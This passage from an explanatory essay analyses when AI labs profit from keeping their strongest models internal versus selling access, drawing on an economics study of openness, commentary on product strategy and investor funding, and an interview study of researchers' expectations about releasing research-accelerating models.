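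They also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models get better. If q is a model's quality, the effect of greater openness on adoption is proportional to:

6.453 − 14.923q

At the median quality of 0.169, openness clearly increases adoption. Above about 0.43 it reduces adoption, possibly because few developers have enough compute to run the best models themselves. The economists also included a cost of openness specific to companies near the front of the field. They estimated it to be close to zero, but they think this is because the decline in openness's effect on adoption as quality rises already captures much of the same pattern.

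This is indirect evidence about API sales, because none of the models in the study was closed and publishing weights exposes far more than selling access does. The estimate of future benefits also assumes that companies chose the most profitable degree of openness. If some published their weights out of conviction or by mistake, the resulting costs could be wrongly counted as an investment in the future. Still, the study identifies a benefit that a simple comparison of sales and secrecy leaves out. If customers' feedback saved the lab in the starting example half a month on its next model, d would fall from 2 to 1.5 and W would have to exceed $12 billion.

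A lab learns more from customers who use its own products than from those who use its models through another company's product. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* points out that companies such as Cursor can record which changes users prefer and train their own models on the results, so the lab doesn't get all of that feedback.

### Could products replace the lost sales?

Big Technology argues that the best way to earn money from a model depends on how far ahead the lab is. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high price. If several labs are level, access becomes cheap, and most of the profit goes to whoever makes the best products and has the compute to run them. A lab with a narrow lead may do best by keeping its top model to itself and using it to build products that competitors can't build with older ones. In July 2026, Big Technology judged that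 OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position, and it expected labs to end up competing with their customers' products anyway.

This argument concerns M, because profits from new products would replace some of the profits from selling access. If the lab in the starting example made $8 billion from such products within six months, W would have to exceed only $5 billion. But a new software business usually needs more than six months to find customers. A rival one month behind could also sell an equally good model to every other software company before the lab had finished its products. Big Technology proposes the strategy for a lab with a narrow lead, but it works better with a lead of a year.

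When Altman rejected the idea in July, he also said, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." His statements don't bind OpenAI. The company's continued sale of its Astra models is better evidence of its intentions, though it has also used a stronger model internally for months without selling it.

Labs could also use this strategy for safety reasons. According to Mills, some people think the strongest models should stay inside the companies while outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A lab that considered its model too dangerous to release could save part of M this way.

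Competition makes M harder to predict in either case. A lab that hides its model while rivals release similar ones loses customers without keeping anything exclusive. The first months of sales are worth the most because a lab can charge a high price only until rivals arrive, and a lab that waits may never recover that revenue.

Investors' money can make up for lost sales for a while, as it did for Anthropic in November. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic might raise another $250 billion to $500 billion, but that $1 trillion is very unlikely. Raising $500 billion would cover a little over half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments. So a lab can use investors' money to hide one model for six months, but it probably can't hide every model for years.

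### What do AI researchers expect?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether labs would publicly release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two were at nonprofits.

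Of the twenty people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would vary between companies. The table shows how many of the 25 interviews included each reason. The same person could mention reasons on both sides.

| Reason | Interviews | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Keeping it internal |
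| Limited compute | 10 | Keeping it internal |
| Preventing misuse or copying | 6 | Keeping it internal |
| Need for revenue and investment | 10 | Release |
| Government intervention | 7 | Release |
| Business model and company culture | 6 | Mostly release |
| Outsiders know more about other fields | 4 | Release |
| Secrets leak anyway | 3 | Release |

Most of these reasons correspond to quantities in the rule. Competitive advantage is W × d, limited compute is U, and the need for revenue is M. The researchers broadly agreed on which factors matter but disagreed on how much each is worth.

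One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If that were true of all the machines in the starting example, compute costing $6 billion would be worth $60 billion to the lab's research. Keeping the model secret would then be worth more than selling it, even if selling it didn't shorten the lab's lead. But the value of extra compute should fall as researchers run out of their best experiments. Anthropic serves customers for a little over $5 per dollar of compute, which also suggests that the research value is below $10 per dollar, although the company needs customers' money and can't choose freely.

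A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely labs are to keep such models secret, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue. Anthropic has since raised almost six times that amount in one month. Investors have provided more money than the founder assumed, but the labs' costs have also grown.

The main thing the rule leaves out is the risk of government intervention. One researcher at a leading company predicted that the FBI would raid a lab that kept a powerful model to itself, while others expected the government to gradually demand tests and access. Even a small chance of losing control of the model would make secrecy less valuable. But releasing a powerful model can also lead a government to intervene, as happened when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5.

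The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find convincing than of what labs will do. Field and colleagues recruited people through publications, workshops, personal contacts and recommendations rather than at random, and only 14% of those they invited took part. One researcher grouped the reasons without a second person checking, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves, while only half clearly expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, so the result depends on how the researchers worded and counted the answers.
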